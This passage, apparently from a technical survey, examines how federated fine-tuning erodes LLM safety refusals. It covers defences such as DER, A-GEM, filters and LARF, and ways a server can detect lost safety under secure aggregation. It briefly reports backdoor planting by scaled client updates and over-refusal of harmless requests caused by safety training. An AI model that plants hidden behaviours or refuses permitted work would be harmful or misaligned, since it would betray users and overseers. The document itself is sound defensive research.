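| Refresh Learning | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | 22.0, 87.3, 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 | 22.6, 95.4, 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7, 2.1, 4.3 | 20.4, 94.5, 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8, 1.6, 8.7 | 23.8, 92.2, 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0, 2.2, 9.3 | 22.8, 90.4, 14.6 |

Refresh Learning preserved safety best but lost eight points on sentiment classification. *Unforgotten Safety* recommends DER overall, partly because it also worked well when 10% or more of the data was harmful. A-GEM seems at least as good for benign clients, since it kept the attack success rate below 2% and matched ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three tasks.

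This comparison does not include plain safety-data mixing. The paper tested mixing only on data that was 10% harmful, where attack success rates were 5.8% to 7.2%, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for DER. It is therefore unknown whether DER or A-GEM would protect a benign client any better than training on the same refusals.

LoRA makes several of these methods easier to run on a client. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so DER stores 3.2 million scores for a 100-token refusal. If the federation started from an aligned model and trains only an adapter, a client can recompute these scores by switching the adapter off instead of storing them. LwF can get its reference the same way. A-GEM needs the safety examples and a second gradient, while EWC and Refresh Learning need a measure of each weight's importance, which the server could compute in advance.

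Clients should compare their models with the original aligned model in every round. If they instead used the model they received at the start of each round, they would be protecting a model that had already lost some of its refusals, and small losses could still add up across rounds. No one has run these methods in a federation of benign clients.

### Filters for harmful text

In two federated studies, clients screened their own data before training. Clients in both studies held a good deal of harmful text, so they were honest but not benign.

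Noh and Baek combine a filter on the clients with Constitutional AI on the server. Clients use Llama Guard 3, a language model with eight billion weights, to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, and discard whatever it marks as unsafe. In Constitutional AI, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it. The server first trains the shared model to give the revised answers, then uses DPO to make them more probable than the originals. It does this for 50 steps after every round.

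| Protection | Safe AdvBench answers (phrase matching) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6% | 6.8 |
| None | 72.5% | 2.7 |
| Filter on clients | 81.2% | 2.4 |
| Constitutional AI on the server | 96.2% | 5.8 |
| Both | 96.3% | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the server. The filter barely improved the AdvBench score once Constitutional AI was in place, although it did raise accuracy from 57.3% to 63.7% on a test of choosing the better of two answers. This is evidence against relying on the clients alone, at least when all they do is remove data.

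The filter's error rates help explain the result. It found 73.7% of the harmful answers, and 56.7% of what it flagged was harmful. At these rates, it would have missed about 1,600 of the federation's 6,000 harmful answers and discarded about 3,400 of its 14,000 acceptable ones. The harmful share of the training data would have fallen from 30% to about 13%.

*FedDetox* uses a much smaller filter and keeps the examples it flags. MobileBERT, a classifier with 25 million weights, learns to imitate Llama Guard 3 and then runs on each client's device. When it flags a request, the client pairs it with a standard refusal and uses DPO to train the model to prefer that refusal to the original harmful answer. Ten clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 rounds on data that was 40% harmful. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 10.8% before training and 30.8% after training without protection.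 Discarding the flagged examples lowered the rate after training to 25.6%, and training on the refusal pairs instead lowered it to 14.0%.

The gap between 25.6% and 14.0% is the most useful result here, because both runs used the same filter. Removing harmful text helped only a little, while training on refusals brought the model close to its original safety, which supports safety-data mixing more than filtering. But the protected model scored 38.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, compared with 45.8% for a model trained only on harmless data.

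In a benign federation, both filters would change little. If none of a client's 500 requests is harmful, a perfect filter removes nothing, and *FedDetox* creates no refusals because it makes them only from harmful requests. The client would still need safety examples from elsewhere.

### Finding harmless examples that weaken refusals

Training on an example can weaken a model's refusals even if the example's text is harmless. Filters such as Llama Guard classify only the text, so they miss these examples.

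Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, propose a method called LARF that looks for such examples in the model's internal states. It works in three steps:

1. It strengthens and weakens each layer of the aligned model by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model then refuses a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. The layer with the largest effect is the most safety-sensitive one, which was the 13th in Llama3-8B.
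2. At that layer, it records the model's average internal state for harmful requests with refusals, $r_{\text{safe}}$, and for the same requests with harmful answers, $r_{\text{unsafe}}$.
3. It gives each training example, with internal state $r$, the score

$$\cos(r,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,r_{\text{safe}})$$

A high score means that the example resembles compliance with a harmful request more than a refusal, whatever its subject. Training on high-scoring examples does weaken safety more. After Llama3.1-8B was trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, its attack success rate on HarmBench was 39.0%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples and 0% for the 1,000 with the lowest scores. The high-scoring examples tended to have long answers, and more than half were written point by point, which is at least about twice the usual share.

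Removing such examples from a realistic dataset helped much less. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or maths and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table gives attack success rates, first for the random baseline and then for LARF, on DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen to be hard for fine-tuned models.

| Model | Code | Medical | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
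| Llama3-8B | 28.00% → 22.00% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.50% → 10.25% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 14.50% → 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.50% → 31.50% | 25.75% → 20.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The improvement was at most six points, and less than one point in five of the nine cases. Task scores stayed within about one point of the baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss and suggest combining it with safer training methods. Guo and colleagues reached a similar result when they selected examples by their gradients.

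Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, object that LARF's search for a sensitive layer takes too much computation. Their method takes the average difference between the model's internal states when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, and scores each training example by how far it would shift the model in that direction. It chooses the layer with a formula that measures how clearly the two behaviours separate at each layer. They based the method on their finding that, after benign fine-tuning, Llama3-8B could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had risen.

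A federation would need to decide how much data each client removes. If every client drops the riskiest 20% of its examples, a client with only low-risk data loses 100 of its 500 examples for no benefit, and one with mostly high-risk data keeps hundreds that do damage. A common cut-off score would avoid this if all clients use the same model and reference examples. But some clients might then lose most of their data, for instance a company whose examples are all step-by-step repair instructions.

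### Objections to protection on the clients

The computation required is a serious obstacle for some of these methods and trivial for others. Replacing 15 ordinary examples with safety examples adds no training steps. LwF adds a pass through the aligned model for every example. LARF needed half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor to score Alpaca, but a client with 500 examples has about one-hundredth as many to score, and a client that can train an eight-billion-weight model already needs roughly that much memory. Llama Guard 3 is the least suitable for small devices, because each client must run a second large model. The classifier in *FedDetox* is about one-sixtieth the size of the model being trained. *FedDetox* describes the added computation as negligible, which is plausible, but reports no measurements on a phone or similar device.

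Training on refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues found that such refusals became more common as they added safety examples, while the gains in safety shrank. *Unforgotten Safety* measured these refusals on three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous, after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. Models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of these requests, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% for LwF and about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The rate for ordinary fine-tuning is low partly because that model complied with almost everything.

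DER's memory may partly explain the excessive refusal. The original safety training included 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the memory held only harmful requests and refusals. An obvious remedy is to add some of the harmless requests to the memory, though the paper did not test this. Training on many refusals doesn't always make a model refuse too much. In *FedDetox*, a large share of the training examples became refusals, yet the model refused 5.6% of the safe requests in a similar test, down from 7.2% before training.

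The examples may not suit a client's language or field. Pham and colleagues rely on a fixed list of harm categories and leave specialised fields to later work. A general list might contain nothing about forged prescriptions, which would matter to a federation of pharmacies. The clearest evidence of poor fit comes from Noh and Baek's filter, which found only 0.5% of the harmful answers, or about 30 in 6,000, before they trained it on examples from their own dataset. The text was in English, so language was not the problem. The filter's definition of harm was probably narrower than the dataset's, which includes biased or controversial opinions.

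Clients could write a few refusals themselves or have the aligned model draft them in the local language. LwF needs no matching examples, but it directly preserves the model's behaviour only on the client's own data, which in a benign federation contains no harmful requests. Its good results suggest that this protection extends to refusals. Those tests were in English too, so they don't show whether training in one language preserves refusals in another.

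Finally, a server that sends out safety examples cannot check whether clients train on them. Benign clients follow instructions by definition, but an outdated program or a battery-saving setting could still skip this step. Occasional failures should weaken the protection without removing it. In the calculation at the start of this section, if half of the clients left out the safety examples, the average pull towards refusing would halve and the loss would settle at roughly 0.6 instead of 0.3, still far below 3.0. But the federation needs a way to detect when failures become common.

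## What a server can check when it cannot inspect client updates

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, so the server cannot tell which client weakened the model's refusals or whether a client skipped its safety examples. But the server still holds the aggregated model and can detect a loss of safety by testing it on enough harmful requests in the right languages.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

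*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol designed at Google for phones that train a keyboard model. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose the updates from clients A, B and C, converted to whole numbers, would change one parameter by 7, 12 and 5. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 132 becomes 32 and −5 becomes 95. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 85, and B and C share 23.

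| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +40, +85 | 32 |
| B | 12 | −40, +23 | 95 |
| C | 5 | −85, −23 | 97 |

The three messages add up to 224, which wraps around to 24, the sum of 7, 12 and 5. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client's update was. To keep FedAvg's weights, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and submits that number too. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

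If a client drops out after agreeing on masks with the others, the masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore hold shares of each other's secrets, and enough clients together can rebuild the missing masks. A dishonest server could abuse this by pretending that a client had dropped out. To prevent that, each client also adds a private mask, and the others help remove either its private mask or its shared masks, but never both.

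Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 16,384 clients and about 16.8 million numbers per update, each client sends 1.98 times as much data as it would without masks. A client fine-tuning Llama-2-7B would send an update of that size if it trained rank-32 LoRA on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers.

The server still receives the sum of the updates and can compute the new shared model from it. But it cannot compare or classify individual updates, so robust averaging rules and trained detectors do not work as designed. For the same reason, the server cannot trace damage to a particular client, though it can still repair the shared model.

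### The claim that federated privacy hides failures

Privacy in federated learning could hide a loss of safety until users encounter it. Oh and Bui call such problems "silent failures" and describe six kinds, grouped by where they arise:

- In the clients' data: amplified bias, and miscalibration, where the model is confident but wrong.
- In combining the clients' adapters: fairness collapse, where the model serves some clients much worse than others, and adaptation misalignment, where narrow local training damages general abilities or safety.
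- In the system over time: worse performance outside the clients' own domains, and alignment erosion.

One paper defines alignment erosion as a gradual decline in a model's safety alignment, persona or factual reliability, even when its accuracy on the clients' tasks stays high. A server that monitors only task accuracy would miss this decline. The paper adds that the server cannot score each client's model, because it never receives that model's answers.

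To show that current tools leave a gap, Oh and Bui rated twelve benchmarks on whether they measure each failure. Their ratings for alignment erosion were:

| Type of benchmark | Measured directly | Measured partly | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | None | FedLLM-Bench | LEAF, FedScale, FLamby, FLHetBench, PFLlib |
| Centralised | DecodingTrust, JailbreakBench, TrustLLM, HarmBench | HELM | BIG-bench |

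The ratings involve judgement, as Oh and Bui acknowledge, but the pattern is clear. Their explanation for the gap is less convincing. They call it structural because centralised benchmarks need access to the model, which federated privacy restricts. Privacy does restrict access to the clients' own models, but usually not to the aggregated one. For the aggregated model, the gap is mostly a matter of habit, since a server can run HarmBench on it as any other developer would, and Ye and colleagues scored their aggregated models on AdvBench.

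Some systems, such as *EIFL* (2026), also hide the global model from the server, so the clients would have to test it. EIFL's overhead measurements cover models of up to 80,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

*SAFELearning* (2021) raises a different objection, that a server may have no validation data to detect an attack. This is a serious problem for medical or financial tasks, where the relevant data is private. It matters less for testing refusals, because anyone can download AdvBench.

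### How many requests a test needs

Even with full access to the aggregated model, a server can miss a small loss of safety if it asks too few questions. Suppose that the original model answers 2% of harmful requests harmfully and the aggregated model answers 4%. If the server tests the two models on separate random samples, the number of requests it needs for each model is about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

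With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$, which gives

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0384)}{0.0004}\approx 1{,}140$$

AdvBench has only 520 requests. Two models with harmful-answer rates of 2% and 4% would give about 10 and 21 harmful answers, and the server would have a 47% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests per model, it could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the rate reached about 5.2%.

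Testing the old and new models on the same requests can help, because some requests are harder to refuse than others. The server can then ignore requests where both models give the same result, and compare how many only the new model answers harmfully with how many only the old one does.

| Only the new model harmful | Only the old model harmful | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | about 400 |
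| 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 3.9% | 1.9% | about 1,140 |

In the first row, the new model fails on every prompt the old model failed on, plus some others, so AdvBench would be large enough. In the last row, the two models' failures are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed. The server should have both models always choose the most probable next word, because random sampling would create disagreements unrelated to training.

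Errors by the judge increase the number of requests needed to detect a difference between two models. If a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 5% of safe ones, true harmful-answer rates of 2% and 4% appear as 6.9% and 8.8%, and an unpaired test needs about 3,100 requests per model.

If a server tests the model after each of 100 rounds, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect about five false alarms even if the model never changes. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 100 rounds near 5% takes about 2,700 requests per test. The server should also compare each version with the original aligned model, not the previous round's, so that it catches gradual losses of alignment.

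AdvBench, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench (440 requests) together contain 1,290 harmful requests. An organisation that can train the model can easily generate an answer to each.

### Languages and fields the test leaves out

A large test can still miss a loss of safety if it is only in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,000 harmless instruction examples, checked them for anything related to safety and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small aligned models with LoRA, one language at a time, with three random seeds each. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on, using translated requests that native speakers had reviewed.

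After training on the Portuguese examples, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But its compliance with harmful English requests generally fell after training in other languages, so English-only tests on the server could have made the model seem safer.

Hawkins and colleagues give exact figures for the smallest models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied.

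| Model | Training language | English test, before → after | Test in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
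| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Testing only in the clients' language would not be enough either, because Llama trained on Hindi became safer in Hindi but much less safe in English. Qwen's apparent improvement may reflect general damage, since the model also complied less with harmless requests.

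The aggressive training settings probably exaggerate the changes. With a LoRA scaling factor one quarter as large, Gemma-3-1B trained on Portuguese rose to only 36.8% in English but still reached 42.5% in Portuguese. At this setting, an English test would have missed most of the damage.

These are single-party experiments on models with at most four billion weights, and none mixes languages. They don't show what happens when a server averages updates from clients who write in different languages, but they are still good reason to test in every language the clients use. With nine languages, the server would need about 10,000 requests per model to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in each language.

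In specialised fields, a server that cannot see the clients' data may not know which test requests to add. Clients could suggest some without revealing their records. Personalised models are even harder to check, because the server never receives them.

### What a check on individual clients could establish

Several methods would let a server learn something about individual clients without reading their updates. They differ in what a successful check establishes and what the server learns.

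| Method | What a successful check establishes | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a norm bound | The update is no longer than a set limit | Whether the client passed |
| Proof of correct training | The update came from the prescribed training on fixed data | Whether the client passed |
| Trusted hardware | An approved program processed the update | Whatever the program reports |
| Sums over small groups | The group's average model passed a safety test | The sum of the group's updates |
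| Safety test run by the client | The client's model passed, if the client is honest | A score, or only a total over clients |

### Proving that an update is small

Most of the cryptographic work concerns the length, or norm, of an update. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system in which the server can enforce a limit on updates it cannot read. It relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A client commits to a number $x$ by sending

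$$C(x,r)=g^x h^r$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is random. The commitment hides $x$, and the client cannot later claim to have committed to another number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

$$C(x_1,r_1)\,C(x_2,r_2)=C(x_1+x_2,\;r_1+r_2)$$

The server can add up the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the hidden update is within a set limit and reveals nothing else about it.

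A limit on the norm, or size, of each client's update works well against an attacker who multiplies an update so that it outweighs the others. Lycklama and colleagues found, in tests on image classifiers, that one client could plant a hidden behaviour in a single round by scaling its update 30 or 100 times, and that a norm limit stopped this. They also found that norm limits do much less against attacks on rare inputs.

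The cost grows with the number of parameters. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, reduce it with a random check. The server draws $k$ random vectors $b_1,\dots,b_k$, and the client proves that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\langle b_t,u\rangle^2$$

is below a threshold. On average this sum is proportional to the squared length of the update $u$, so a long update is very likely to exceed the threshold. With 1,000 random vectors, an update 1.2 times the limit will probably pass, but one 1.4 times the limit will almost certainly fail.

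The next table scales both systems' measurements linearly to an adapter with 16.8 million parameters, as in the Llama-2-7B example above. The two groups used different computers, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the systems.

| System | Parameters | Client time | Server time per client | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues, measured | 262,000 | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB |
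| Lycklama and colleagues, extended | 16.8 million | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes | 4.8 GB |
| Zhu and colleagues, measured | 1 million | 79 s | 13 s | 31 MB |
| Zhu and colleagues, extended | 16.8 million | 22 minutes | 4 minutes | 520 MB |

The extended figures leave out memory use, which could be the main obstacle. On a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, all three earlier systems that Zhu and colleagues tested ran out at one million parameters. A smaller adapter would help a lot: at rank 1, the same matrices need about 524,000 numbers, which both methods could process in minutes.

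*EIFFeL* (2021) allows any public rule for accepting updates and has the clients check one another. This flexibility adds a lot of overhead. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Zhu and colleagues measured 26 minutes of computation and 12.5 gigabytes of communication per client. The rule could in principle require that the client's model still refuses harmful requests, but the clients would then have to run a model with billions of weights inside the cryptographic protocol. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) mentions rules for *EIFFeL* that check an update's length or direction, but none that check the model's answers.

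### Why a small update can still reduce safety

A norm bound limits how far an update moves the model but ignores where the model ends up. In the approximation by Springer and colleagues, the loss of alignment is half the squared movement times the curvature in that direction. With invented numbers, suppose that the curvature is 1,000 in a direction on which refusals depend and 0.01 in a direction that matters little. An update of length 0.1 then costs

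$$\tfrac12\times1000\times0.1^2=5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac12\times0.01\times0.1^2=0.00005$$

depending only on its direction. Both updates have the same length, so both pass.

A stricter limit of 0.01 would reduce the larger loss to 0.05 after one round. But if the clients' updates keep moving the model in the same direction, it will have moved by 0.1 after ten rounds and the loss will be 5 again, even though every update was within the limit.

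The multilingual experiments also suggest that small changes are not always safe. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifted the difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance, but in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B they went with more refusals. Because these are shifts in internal states rather than weights, the result doesn't directly test a norm bound.

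Kim and colleagues found that models further from the aligned original tended to be less safe, so limiting the total distance may help. The server can do this without cryptography because it holds both the original and the aggregated model. It can measure the distance between them and shrink the change if it is too large. A benign client will also shorten its own update when told to, so a cryptographic proof of the update's length is useful mainly when a client may be dishonest or faulty.

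Checking an update's direction would be closer to what the server needs. Zhu and colleagues explain how to extend their system so that a client proves its update points sufficiently towards a public reference vector. A server could try a vector that strengthens refusals, but many harmless updates may be nearly perpendicular to it and fail the check. It is also uncertain which vector to use, as with weight editing.

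### Proofs of correct training

A client could instead prove that it trained as instructed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built zero-knowledge proofs for LoRA training that cover every calculation from the model's output to the updated adapter. The verifier can confirm that the calculations are correct without seeing the training data or the weights.

For one training example on a model with three billion weights, generating the proof took 122 seconds and the commitments another 156 seconds on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took less than two seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof and commitments together took about 800 seconds.

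A client in the federation of Ye and colleagues trains on 160 examples per round. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of examples, proving one round would take about 12 hours with the smaller model and 36 hours with the larger one. Proving a whole batch at once may take less time per example, but the method is still far from practical on a phone. A federation would also have to link each proof to the masked update that the client sends.

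The more basic limitation is that correct training can weaken refusals. A benign client that trains correctly on harmless maths problems would pass the check, regardless of the effect on the model's safety. The proof would be more useful if the server required clients to include its own safety examples in their training data, because the server could then verify that they had used them. Liao and colleagues did not test this.

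### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can run more complicated checks. A protected part of the processor runs a program that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and it can send others a signed statement of which program it ran. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) names trusted computing as an alternative to cryptographic protocols for revealing only the aggregate to the server.

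Trusted hardware could receive the clients' updates, apply each one to the shared model, test the result on harmful requests, and release only the sum of the updates and a list of the clients whose updates failed. It could also run an update classifier. This would restore most of the checks that secure aggregation prevents, and the tests would measure refusals directly. Clients would have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the approved program instead of the server.

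Neither that paper nor Bonawitz and colleagues, who also mention trusted hardware, measured its overhead for a language model. The protected memory would have to hold the model, which takes about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights at 16 bits each. Testing 100 clients on 1,140 requests each would require 114,000 answers per round, so testing only a random sample of clients would make sense.

A simpler solution, used in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), is to give the aggregator the updates in plaintext and have it prove that it followed the agreed rule for selecting and combining them. This protects clients from a careless or dishonest aggregator but doesn't keep their updates private from it.

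### Sums over small groups

The server could also run secure aggregation separately in small groups and test each group's average model. Suppose that one of 100 clients sends an update that alone would raise the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points, and assume, as a rough approximation, that averaging divides this effect by the number of clients. Averaging all 100 clients would raise the rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, and the server would need about 81,000 requests per model to detect the change. In a group of ten, the rate would rise to 4%, which the server could detect with 1,140 requests per model. Testing all ten groups would take 11,400 requests.

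Assigning clients to new random groups each round would narrow the search quickly. In each round, any other client has a one in eleven chance of sharing a group with the damaging client. If the server correctly identifies the damaging client's group in two rounds, on average fewer than one other client will have been in both groups.

Testing clients in small groups also weakens their privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model with a separate parameter for each word, where a change to a parameter reveals that somebody typed that word. This reveals little about any one person in a sum over 10,000 people but much more in a group of ten, where the server could narrow down who typed a rare word in the same way that it finds a damaging client. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) describes TurboAgg, a protocol that also divides clients into groups, but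 to reduce communication rather than to test their models.

Grouping clients helps only when they differ. If they all weaken refusals by the same amount, every group's model will look like the overall average.

### Safety tests run by clients

The easiest way for a server to check a client's model is to have the client test it. The server sends out a set of harmful requests, and each client scores its model on them before and after local training. This tests refusals directly and needs no new cryptography. It also works for personalised models, which the server cannot test itself.

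Clients can submit their scores through secure aggregation, so the server need not learn which client did badly. An average alone could hide a group of less safe models. If 90 clients have models with a safety rate of 99% and ten have models at 40%, the average is still 93.1%. Each client could instead submit a list with a 1 in the position for its score range and zeros elsewhere. The server would learn only the sum of these lists, which shows how many clients fall in each range but not which ones.

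If clients are benign, the server may not need to know whose models fail a safety test, because those clients can withhold their updates, train again with more safety examples or repair their personalised models. Small losses of safety would still go undetected, because a client that asks 520 questions has as much trouble as the server in telling 2% from 4%. If many clients share a small loss, testing the aggregated model remains the better way to find it.

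Running the test takes a lot of computation for a small device. Generating 520 answers may take longer than training on 160 examples, and judging them with MD-Judge requires another model with seven billion parameters. Phrase matching needs much less computation but would miss models that apologise and then comply with a harmful request. Clients could test only occasionally, or send their answers to the server for judging, although the answers might reveal something about their private data.

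A dishonest client can report any safety score it likes. This matters less in a benign federation, where a faulty test program is the more likely problem. The server can check for faulty programs by sending every client the same reference model, whose safety rate it already knows, and looking for scores that don't match that rate.
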